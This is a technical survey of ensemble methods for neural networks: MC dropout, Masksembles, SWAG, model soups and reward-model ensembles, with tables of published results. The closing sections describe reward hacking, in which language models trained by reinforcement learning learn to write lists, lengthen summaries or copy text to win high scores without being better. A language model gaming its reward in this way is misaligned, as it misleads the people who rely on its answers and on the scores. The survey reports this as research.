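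For a finite model with D random features, the variance of the predictions over random draws of the features is roughly v/D, where v is a constant for a given input. Averaging M such models reduces the variance to roughly v/(MD), the same as for a single model with MD features. Since the ensemble and the single model also have the same average prediction, their errors should be similar. Dern and colleagues found this pattern in random-feature models and in small neural networks trained on California house prices.

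Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result under different assumptions in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*. If the total number of features is fixed and the weight penalty is tuned, a single model always has the lowest expected error. Overparameterised ensembles come close to that error.

These models can't learn new features, which may matter. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train language models when data is limited but compute is not, training repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). They trained single models with up to 1.4 billion weights, tuning the weight decay for each size, and projected that the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, they projected that the loss would approach 3.34 as members were added, and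 three members were enough to get below 3.43. Both limits are extrapolations, but the one for single models varied by at most 0.02 across random seeds.

Training each member for longer with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's projected limit further, to 3.27, although these settings were not the best for a single model. This resembles the older pattern in which worse members can make a better ensemble. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained members learn different features of the data, any of which would be enough for many predictions. They also trained a single 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. One network could therefore represent much of what the ensemble had learned, although ordinary training of larger networks did not achieve this.

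*Scaling Laws* papers describe how loss falls as models grow, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to the choice between S models with N weights each and one model with SN weights. Under its assumed laws, the ensemble has the lower loss when

c(1 − 1/S)N^(−γ) > a(1 − S^(−α))N^(−α)

The left side is the gain from averaging and the right side is the gain from a larger model, with a and c as constants. The exponent γ describes how fast the spread between members shrinks as they grow, and α describes how fast their loss falls. The spread shrinks more slowly than the loss, so the ensemble eventually outperforms the single model. This result requires training data to grow in the proportion that makes best use of compute. If some of the single model's compute can also go to training on more data, the ensemble outperforms it only at a larger size.

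### When disagreement is the output

A larger network can replace an ensemble's averaged prediction, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the predictions of individual members. How much this matters depends on what the comparison is used for.

Disagreement among ensemble members can be a worse signal for flagging unfamiliar images than a single network's uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five 50-layer residual networks and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including wildlife, textures and medical photographs. The table gives averages over the nine sets. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Energy is computed from the raw class scores before they become probabilities.

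| Detection score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.860 | 62% |
| Single network, energy | 0.886 | 48% |
| Ensemble, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | 0.835 | 79% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 58% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 0.881 | 57% |
| Ensemble, average member energy | 0.902 | 43% |

The JSD, which measures only disagreement, did worse than the entropy of one network. When all members spread their probability over many classes, they have little room to disagree, so the JSD can be low even on clearly unfamiliar images. It did best on only one dataset, a set of images chosen because they fool a network into confident predictions. Xia and Bouganis argue that the ensemble helps because its members make different detection errors, and averaging their scores reduces those errors. In this account, diversity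 helps by improving the average score, rather than by signalling that an image is unfamiliar.

Gillis and Trappenberg take the opposite view, that the diversity of a method's predictions indicates the quality of its uncertainty estimates. But they compare different methods, and deep ensembles are usually both more accurate and more diverse than the alternatives.

The case for disagreement is stronger in regression, where a network that outputs only a number provides no entropy to measure its uncertainty. In the car experiments of Tangsali and colleagues, the spread between separate networks distinguished estate cars from fastbacks, and a larger network of the same kind would not have provided that spread. A network can be trained to predict its own variance, but in the boron nitride study of Willow and colleagues, a deep ensemble detected unfamiliar solids far better than such a network did.

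A single network's uncertainty can also mislead when choosing data to label, since it may be high only because the label is noisy. By the squared-error identity, the ensemble members' average error on an input is at least as large as their diversity there, so if they disagree widely, at least some of them must be wrong. Small disagreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they may all share an error.

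Krogh and Vedelsby tested this on a one-dimensional function, starting with one labelled example. At each step, they added the input on which their five networks disagreed most, out of 800 random candidates. Over 40 runs, this gave clearly lower and more consistent errors than adding examples at random. This evidence comes from a very simple problem without noise. Not every kind of spread works, since the examples chosen using MC dropout on the engine data were worse than random ones.

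There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Dern and colleagues show that, in random-feature models, the variance between members equals the expected squared difference between one member and an infinitely wide model. The variance therefore measures how much a prediction would change with more features, and the inputs where it is high need not be those where more data would help. The two coincide under the common assumption that the features are Gaussian, but with ReLU features the variance differed substantially from a Gaussian process's uncertainty. Abe and colleagues also advise caution in using ensemble variance for active learning and reinforcement learning.

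Thompson sampling explores by drawing from several plausible sets of estimates, and an ordinary larger network supplies only one. Experiments by Osband and colleagues support using an ensemble here, but only if random functions are added to its members.

Larger members may make all these uses harder. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) considers an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. As each member averages over more models, the members' predictions converge and the JSD between them approaches zero, even though the training data stay the same. In random forests, measured epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as each forest gained trees. The variance of v/D in random-feature models falls with width for a similar reason. Choosing larger, more similar members can therefore improve an ensemble's predictions while making its disagreement less useful as a warning.

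### Low diversity in MC dropout and SWAG

The variance between sampled networks' predictions equals the amount by which averaging them reduces squared error, compared with the networks' average squared error. A user can measure this variance without labels. Low variance means averaging will help little, but the individual networks may already be accurate. SWA produces a single network, so it has no diversity, yet it often predicts better than an ordinarily trained network.

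High variance does not guarantee a useful gain either. A typical MC dropout sample is a network with some of its units switched off, which the user would not otherwise choose. In the earlier network with four hidden units, averaging over all the masks reduces the squared error by 30 compared with a typical mask, but standard dropout achieves the same reduction in one pass.

An ensemble with low diversity can still be well calibrated on familiar data. Averaging nearly identical members leaves any overconfidence in place, but temperature scaling can correct it. Low diversity can do more harm under distribution shift, because averaging members that hardly differ can't lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

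Agreement between such members is also weak evidence that a prediction is right. Tangsali and colleagues point out that even separately trained networks give a narrow spread around a wrong answer if their errors are highly correlated. The user can still check the entropy or energy of a classifier's predictions, but when a regression network outputs only a number, low diversity may leave no warning that the prediction is wrong.

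## Under what conditions do dropout and single-run methods produce useful diversity?

Raising the dropout rate or the learning rate makes the members of a single-run ensemble differ more, but it usually makes each member less accurate. The extra diversity is useful if it improves the averaged prediction, or if it appears mainly on inputs where the network is likely to be wrong.

### The dropout rate

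Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, measured spread and accuracy on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits (EMNIST), predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), and predicting film ratings (MovieLens), once as a number and once as one of five classes. They applied dropout only to the fully connected layers. The table compares 100 dropout passes with 100 separately trained networks. It gives the average spread of the dropout predictions as a percentage of the ensemble's, followed by the prediction scores.

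| Task and score | Spread, rate 0.1 | Spread, rate 0.3 | Score, rate 0.1 | Score, rate 0.3 | Score, rate 0.5 | Score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 89% | 301% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Film ratings as classes, accuracy | 28% | 47% | 46.9% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| Clicks, AUROC | 74% | 119% | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| Film ratings as numbers, squared error | 82% | 90% | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.777 |

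No single dropout rate matched the ensemble's spread on all four tasks. On digits, a rate of 0.1 came close and 0.3 gave three times the ensemble's spread, but on film ratings treated as classes, even 0.3 gave less than half. The scores seem to be averages over individual passes, so they show how much each mask damages the network rather than how good the averaged prediction is. At a rate of 0.3, the masked digit networks had an error rate of 1.8%, versus 0.8% with dropout off. These extra errors probably caused much of their large spread.

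Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly changed the spread of predictions for images of a 0, which the network usually recognised, but clearly increased it for images of a 4, which can look like a 9. This is better than an equal increase on all inputs, although the uncertainty about a 4 that looks like a 9 may be aleatoric.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether two dropout networks trained separately at the same rate had a large spread on the same inputs. When the networks predicted film ratings as numbers, the squared correlation between their spreads was 0.37 with ten passes at a rate of 0.1. It rose to 0.68 with 100 passes, and to 0.84 with 100 passes at a rate of 0.5. A low dropout rate therefore needs more passes to give a repeatable ranking of inputs. A repeatable ranking can still be wrong, and Yu and colleagues leave open how closely it matches the ranking from separate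 networks.

### Which layers to drop, and whether to train with dropout

If dropout acts only before the last layer, all masks use the same features and differ only in which ones they drop. As in the earlier network with four hidden units, the variance of a class score is then q/(1 − q) times the sum of the units' squared contributions, where q is the dropout rate. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight, so even for an image unlike the training data, scores vary widely across masks only if the image produces large activations in units with large weights.

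Dropout in earlier layers also changes the features, but the noise accumulates across layers. The factor q/(1 − q) is 1 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, so nine layers at 0.1 would produce about as much noise as one layer at 0.5 if the noise from each layer simply added up. This fits a result in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, where Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues put dropout before every layer of a 16-layer network and found that the best rate was about 0.1. Ashukha and colleagues found that VGG-16 could not tolerate more than two dropout layers.

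Applying dropout only in late layers saves computation, because everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass and the user needs to compute it only once. If dropout acts only before the last layer of a large image network, 100 passes can take little more computation than one.

Training with dropout also changes the spread. With squared error, the expected loss over random masks is

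(mean prediction − correct value)² + variance across masks

Training with dropout directly reduces the spread of predictions across masks only on the training inputs, which ought to increase the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This contrast doesn't always appear in practice. Foong and colleagues found that the dropout objective also removed the spread between two clusters of data. A network trained without dropout hasn't learned to reduce this spread, so masks added later may disrupt its predictions even on familiar inputs.

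Durasov and colleagues think training with dropout makes the ensemble members too similar. Each training step uses a new mask, so every unit has to work with every possible combination of the others, and the predictions under different masks converge.

### A fixed set of masks

Masksembles, the method that Durasov and colleagues propose, uses a few masks for the whole of training. The user chooses the number of masks N, the number of active units M in each, and a scale S that controls how much the masks overlap. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

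1. Make N rows of zeros, each with M × S positions.
2. In each row, set M random positions to 1.
3. Delete any position that is 0 in every row, and give the layer as many units as there are positions left.
4. For each training example, pick one of the N masks at random and switch off the units where it has a 0.
5. To make a prediction, run the network once with each mask and average the outputs.

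Two masks share M/S active units on average, and together they use 2M − M/S. The overlap, defined as the shared units divided by all the units that either mask uses, is therefore about

(M/S)/(2M − M/S) = 1/(2S − 1)

With S = 1, the masks are identical and the method in effect trains one network. The overlap between masks falls to a third with S = 2 and a fifth with S = 3. As S grows, the masks stop sharing units and the method becomes a deep ensemble inside one large network. If the number of masks, N, grows without limit, training almost never repeats a mask and the method becomes MC dropout with a rate of 1 − 1/S.

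The table compares four masks with four dropout passes and four separate networks. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 16-layer wide residual networks, and the AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers (SVHN). The ImageNet experiments used 50-layer residual networks and masks with an overlap of 0.7.

| Data | Measure | Single network | MC dropout | Masksembles | Deep ensemble |
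|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative size | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training time | 10 min | 12 min | 16 min | 40 min |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 71% | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
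| ImageNet | Relative size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| ImageNet | Training time | 50 h | 80 h | 55 h | 200 h |

On CIFAR-10, Masksembles matched the deep ensemble in less than half the training time. But its network was 2.3 times the size of the single network, and the comparison includes no single network that large. The baseline was also weak. Jordahn and colleagues trained single networks of the same design to 94% accuracy, which leaves much less room for improvement.

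In the ImageNet comparison, which keeps the size constant, Masksembles gained one percentage point of accuracy over the single network, while the deep ensemble gained three. At a constant size, less overlap means narrower members, because each mask uses only 1/S of the units. Reducing the overlap from 0.7 to 0.2 improved the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.02 but lowered the accuracy from 72% to 70%. A fixed set of masks therefore works best in a network with spare capacity. Durasov and colleagues did not measure the members' disagreement, so the evidence that Masksembles increases it is indirect.

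### Masks made of dissimilar units

Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020), in *Dropout Strikes Back*, change only how masks are drawn at prediction time, without altering the trained network. Many units in a layer respond almost identically, so a random mask may keep several copies of one feature and none of another. They measure the correlations between the units' outputs on a set of data, then draw each mask from a determinantal point process, which selects a set of units with probability proportional to the determinant of its correlation matrix. For two units with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², so a pair with a correlation of 0.9 is about a fifth as likely to be selected as an uncorrelated pair. To keep the layer's average output unchanged, they divide each kept unit's output by that unit's probability of being kept.

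The method makes the units within each mask dissimilar, which doesn't necessarily make the masks dissimilar from one another. A small example suggests why it could still help. Suppose four units form two pairs, and the units in each pair always respond alike on familiar inputs. The first pair contributes 2 and 2 to the output, and the second 3 and 3. A version of the method that keeps exactly two units would take one from each pair and double its contribution, so every mask gives 10 and the variance is zero. On an unfamiliar input, the first pair might contribute 0 and 4 instead. The masks then give 6 or 14, with a variance of 16. With ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5, the variance would rise only from 26 to 34. Choosing dissimilar units removes the variance that would be present on every input and leaves the variance that appears when units that usually respond alike no longer do.

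Tsymbalov and colleagues tested this on small regression datasets. They split each at the median of a random input variable, trained on one half and treated the other as unfamiliar. The table gives the share of unfamiliar points whose spread exceeded that of 95% of the training points. If the spread were the same on both halves, the share would be 5%.

| Dataset | MC dropout | Dissimilar units | Dissimilar units, fixed number |
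|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 41% | 52% | 52% |
| Boston house prices | 28% | 54% | 51% |
| Red wine | 27% | 51% | 35% |

The reported variation was 27 to 36 percentage points in every case, and Tsymbalov and colleagues themselves advise caution. On familiar data, one of the two versions had the best log-likelihood on every dataset. The version without a fixed number of units worked well with only ten passes. On ImageNet, with dropout only before the last layer, it took 2% more compute than ordinary MC dropout.

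### Learning rates and the gap between checkpoints

For methods that collect weights during training, a simple model shows how the settings interact. Consider one weight near the minimum of a loss with curvature h. Each training step is

w ← w − α(hw + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is random noise with variance σ², due to the choice of training examples. If αh is small, then after many steps:

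- the variance of the weight is about ασ²/(2h);
- the average extra loss from its movement is about ασ²/4;
- two checkpoints k steps apart have a correlation of (1 − αh)ᵏ.

Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance but also doubles each checkpoint's extra loss. A longer gap between checkpoints makes them more different without making them worse, up to the limit set by the variance.

The gap between checkpoints matters most in flat directions, where h is small and the weights vary most. With α = 0.1 and h = 1, the correlation falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. With h = 0.01, it is still 0.68 after 391 steps, or one epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, and takes about ten epochs to reach 0.02. Checkpoints from consecutive epochs can therefore be close to duplicates in the directions where the weights vary most.

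In this model, the weights stay in the basin however large the gap. Leaving it requires a learning rate high enough to push them over a barrier, and the new network then needs enough training to become accurate. The results for snapshot ensembles fit this explanation. A higher learning rate at each restart usually gave better ensembles, but on ImageNet, cycles that were too short gave hardly any improvement over a single network.

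Searching for a good learning rate can use up the compute that a single-run method saves. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 constant learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 for SWAG and kept the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out data. For the 16-layer wide residual networks, each trial took 100 epochs, as many as training the original network, so one search took as many epochs as training 21 more networks. A user could search once and reuse the result, but for a single model, training an ensemble of five would have taken less compute.

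### Sampling around several solutions

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that sampling a second basin helps more than drawing further samples from the first, because predictions vary little within a basin and a lot between basins. They tested this on a one-dimensional problem where 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a nearly exact answer. A deep ensemble's predictions quickly approached that answer as they added networks. The predictions of a variational method that samples around one solution stayed about equally far from that answer however many samples they drew, and were far too confident between clusters of data.

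Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, combines variety between training runs with variety around each trained network. It trains several networks from separate random weights, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, draws 20 networks from every Gaussian and averages all the predictions. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, but with five runs, each prediction needs 100 forward passes instead of five. For users who can't run that many passes, Wilson and Izmailov also propose MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the SWA networks alone and needs only one pass per run.

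"Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" compared deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, using a 20-layer residual network. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a clearly better log-likelihood than a deep ensemble, even with many training runs. On lightly blurred images, it helped mostly when there were few runs. MultiSWA, which combines the averaged networks from several runs without sampling around them, also beat the deep ensemble, so part of MultiSWAG's gain came from better individual networks. Other corruptions gave similar results.

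Jordahn and colleagues tested larger ensembles on ordinary test data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of 16-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

| Training runs | Deep ensemble | SWA, no sampling | SWAG | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.807 |
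| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.797 |

With one or two runs, local sampling helped. With five or more runs, both sampling methods did worse than plain averaging, while SWA without sampling remained slightly better than the deep ensemble. A second training run improved the log-likelihood more than any amount of sampling around the first.

Calibration may explain why the benefit disappears. With 20 runs instead of one, the deep ensemble's calibration error was lower (0.049 versus 0.066), but SWAG's was higher (0.079 versus 0.020). Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each SWAG model to predict well alone. Averaging several well-calibrated networks that disagree lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, so the ensemble becomes underconfident. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the log-likelihood in almost every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10 with five or ten runs, an intermediate width beat both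 the full Gaussians and no sampling. The best amount of local spread therefore falls as the number of independent networks grows.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The results had stopped improving by 200 samples, so too few samples can't explain the loss. Letting the networks have unequal weights in the average didn't help, since the best weights were almost exactly equal.

These results don't contradict Wilson and Izmailov's, which showed the clearest gains on heavily corrupted images or with few training runs. Storage is another argument against local sampling in large ensembles. Jordahn and colleagues used up to 100 checkpoints for each Gaussian, so one SWAG model could take about as much storage as 100 ordinary networks.

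### Where MC dropout did well

MC dropout performs well on some tasks, but often for reasons other than diverse predictions. In the experiments of Jordahn and colleagues, its best result from a single run was on CIFAR-10 with a large 28-layer wide residual network. They tuned the dropout rate and used dropout both in training and at prediction time. The negative log-likelihood was 0.153, compared with 0.215 for a single ordinary network, so MC dropout did better than an ensemble of two networks (0.161) but worse than one of five (0.134). Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.2%. However, these results did not include temperature scaling. When Ashukha and colleagues applied it, the same design with dropout was equivalent to an ensemble of only 1.4 networks on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain may therefore have come from less overconfident predictions.

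In two of their other tasks, adding dropout sampling to an ensemble helped even with 20 training runs. One was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), using a small language model with no pretraining. With 20 runs, dropout sampling lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.388 to 0.381. The other was predicting the energy of molecules (QM9), where dropout sampling improved the log-likelihood from 3.356 to 3.395.

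Jordahn and colleagues suspect that dropout helped here by acting as better-tuned regularisation, which limits overfitting. The size of the ensembles supports this, because 20 separate networks already provide plenty of diversity. On the molecules, 20 SWA networks without sampling did better still, at 3.424. Running the dropout-trained networks with dropout switched off would show how much of the gain depends on the masks.

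In the regression tests of Tsymbalov and colleagues, ordinary MC dropout usually had a better log-likelihood than an ensemble of five networks without sampling. But the score treated the spread between predictions as the whole uncertainty, apparently with no separate allowance for noise, so it heavily penalised errors when the predictions agreed. For an error of 1, the negative log-likelihood, leaving out a constant, is 10.9 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and 0.5 if it is 1. MC dropout at a rate of 0.5 may have scored better because its spread was large enough to cover the noise, not because the spread was larger on inputs where its errors were larger.

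In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied a case with little overfitting to prevent. They trained networks to reproduce a known formula used in simulating fluid flow, with two inputs and three outputs. The networks had 963 weights and 80,000 noise-free training points.

| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Single network | 0.00068 |
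| Deep ensemble of 40 | 0.00043 |
| MC dropout, 150 passes | 0.00124 |
| Variational method | 0.00335 |

Grogan and colleagues rank MC dropout second among the three methods that estimate uncertainty, but its error was almost twice that of the single ordinary network. The spread of its predictions was also much larger than its errors, so a user might discard accurate predictions. The ensemble's spread was too small in places, and in one region its error was about three times the standard deviation of its members' predictions. The dropout network has so few units that removing each one matters a great deal. Grogan and colleagues expect dropout to vary less in networks with many more weights than data points.

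Some applications need only a ranking of inputs, for example to send the most doubtful tenth of medical scans to a specialist. MC dropout can be useful here even if its spread is the wrong size, because doubling the spread on every input leaves the ranking unchanged. In the image tests of Tsymbalov and colleagues, keeping the inputs whose predictions differed least between masks gave higher accuracy, and choosing dissimilar units improved the ranking further. The entropy of a single network's prediction also ranks inputs and takes one pass, so MC dropout is worth its extra passes only if it ranks them better.

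*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) draws on a comparison of several techniques, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025). The networks estimated blood pressure and detected an irregular heartbeat from the optical pulse sensors found in smartwatches. The best technique depended on the measure and on whether it covered all patients together or smaller groups. In detecting irregular heartbeats, techniques that were reliable overall favoured the more common class. A good average score for MC dropout, or for any other method, could therefore hide poor estimates for patients in the less common class.

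### A test to run first

Since the results vary so much with the task, a user can train two or three independent networks and use them to check a cheaper method:

1. Collect familiar test inputs and some shifted ones that resemble what the system is likely to meet. The shifted inputs don't need labels, because disagreement and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) depend only on predictions.
2. Train the independent networks with the same design and settings as the cheap method's network. If that network trains with dropout, they should too, with dropout switched off at prediction time. Otherwise the comparison mixes diversity with regularisation.
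3. Match the accuracy of individual members on familiar inputs, for example by lowering the dropout rate until a single pass is about as accurate as an independent network. If this isn't possible, divide disagreement by the error rate.
4. Compute disagreement and the JSD for pairs of members and average over the pairs. Using pairs for both methods matters because the JSD tends to rise with the number of members.
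5. Compare how much both measures rise from familiar to shifted inputs, and whether they are high on the same inputs.
6. Compare the averaged predictions with one pass of the same network after temperature scaling, and with plain SWA if the cheap method is SWAG.

For example, suppose independent networks disagree on 8% of familiar inputs and 30% of shifted ones, while equally accurate dropout passes disagree on 4% and 6%. Dropout then has half the ensemble's diversity on familiar inputs, but its disagreement barely rises on shifted ones. If dropout's disagreement instead rose from 4% to 15%, it would be half the ensemble's on both, and it could still be a good warning signal with a suitable threshold.

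Whether MC dropout uses less total compute than an ensemble depends on how many predictions the network makes. A training step on one example takes roughly as much compute as three prediction passes, so training a network for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes about as much as 30 million passes, and training two extra networks takes 60 million. An ensemble of three needs three passes per prediction, while MC dropout with 30 masks needs 30, or 27 more. After about 2.2 million predictions, MC dropout has used more compute than the ensemble, unless its dropout layers are late enough for the passes to share most of their computation. To reduce the compute per prediction, Yu and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the dropout spread from the activations in one ordinary pass. Its predictions explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the spread for numerical film ratings, but only 46%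 to 57% for digits.

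## What changes when every member starts from the same pretrained model?

Many current language and image systems start from a model pretrained on a very large general dataset. Users then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for their own task. Pretraining is usually too expensive to repeat, so the members of an ensemble often share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning. They therefore lack separate random initial weights, which Fort and colleagues found to be a larger source of diversity than the order of the data.

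### Why fine-tuned networks share a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, on chest X-rays, photographs of objects, clip art and quick drawings, with 50,000 training images for each. They compared pairs of fine-tuned networks with pairs trained from random weights. Performance did not drop along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line were slightly more accurate than either end. Pairs trained from random weights had a clear drop in performance between them, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

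So a shared starting point isn't enough. The pretrained network also already has useful features, and fine-tuning changes it relatively little. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 units apart in weight space, while two trained from random weights ended 822 apart. Fine-tuning generally worked better with a lower learning rate, and small steps are less likely to carry the weights over a barrier. Even networks fine-tuned on different kinds of images, such as clip art and photographs, had no barrier between them.

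Sharing a basin made the predictions only a little less diverse. Across the five conditions in the chest X-rays, only one of two fine-tuned networks was right in 13,093 cases, 19% fewer than the 16,207 for two networks trained from random weights, although both pairs made nearly the same number of errors overall. On clip art, the fine-tuned pair also had fewer such cases, but it was much more accurate. About 16% of each fine-tuned network's errors were on images that the other classified correctly, compared with 13% for the networks trained from random weights. These figures come from one pair of each kind, so small differences mean little.

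Later work found straight low-loss paths in other settings. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports one between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, and some mixtures of their weights were more accurate than either model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports such paths between versions of the language model LLaMA tuned with reinforcement learning for different goals.

The earlier variance formula shows what a shared pretrained model costs. Let P be the part of a prediction's variance that comes from the pretraining run, and F the part that comes from fine-tuning. The average of M members then has a variance of

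- P + F/M if they share one pretrained model;
- (P + F)/M if each has its own.

Suppose pretraining contributes a variance of P = 3 and fine-tuning contributes F = 2, so a single network has a variance of 5. Averaging five members reduces this to 3.4 if they share a pretrained model and to 1.0 if each is pretrained separately. The spread between members that share a pretrained model reflects only F, so it doesn't measure errors that come from pretraining.

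### Model soups

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often share a basin, so users can average the weights of separate runs. This averaging fails for networks trained from separate random weights. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. Their main method, the greedy soup, sorts the networks by accuracy on held-out images and adds them to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the average does not get worse. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 networks. The last column of the table is the average accuracy on five datasets of shifted images.

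| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all the weights | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of predictions | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble of predictions | 81.90% | 49.44% |

On ImageNet, the greedy soup achieved 43% of the greedy ensemble's improvement over the best single network, with one pass per prediction. It did better than the greedy ensemble on shifted images. With a much larger image model, a soup of 14 networks reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.93% for the greedy ensemble. Gains on text were smaller, ranging from 0 to 0.8 points across two language models and four classification tasks.

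Fine-tuning doesn't always stay in one basin. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between networks fine-tuned with high learning rates, where averaging predictions worked better than averaging weights. They also derived an approximation for when each is better. For an equal mixture of two networks, it is

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ (V − L″)/8

Here V measures how much the two networks' class scores differ, and L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between them. Compared with the ensemble, the soup does better when L″ is larger and worse when V is larger. Because V weights each class by the soup's predicted probability, it is also small when the soup is very confident.

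With 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, averaging the predictions improved calibration, but averaging the weights into a soup did not have the same effect. Like SWA, a soup is also a single network, so it has no separate members whose predictions can be compared for disagreement.

### Reward models from different pretraining runs

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to choose among answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Such training can lead to reward hacking, where the language model learns to produce answers that get high scores without being good. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members don't all overrate the same bad answers.

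In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much the pretraining run matters. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

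When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two reward models disagreed more often if they came from different pretraining runs. At the largest size, they chose different summaries 60% of the time, compared with 43% for models from the same run. At the smallest size, the figures were 55% and 31%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced more than half as much disagreement as using different pretraining runs.

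The next table shows how this affected the answers. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models and picked the highest-scoring of 64 summaries or 32 chat replies. The figures are the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model.

| Task and reward model size | Single | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
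|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Chat replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Chat replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Chat replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model achieved 38% to 70% of the gain achieved by ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The larger reward model that judged these results had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could make some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the largest size with a different language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single reward models. Separate pretraining was significantly better than shared pretraining on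 summaries but not on chat replies.

Even separately pretrained reward models shared errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of them, about half of the chat replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The members mostly gave higher scores to the same changes, so averaging their scores could not prevent those changes.

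Penalising answers on which the members disagreed helped little. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from the mean score. This did slightly better than the mean alone for small reward models on summaries, but the mean alone was usually the best method or close to it. They suggest that reinforcement learning moves answers into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. They also suggest that MC dropout may fail for the same reason, but they did not test it.

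### Averaging the weights of reward models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights to make the scores more reliable when the language model's answers change during training and when people's preferences are inconsistent. The result is a single reward model, which matters because reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of answers.

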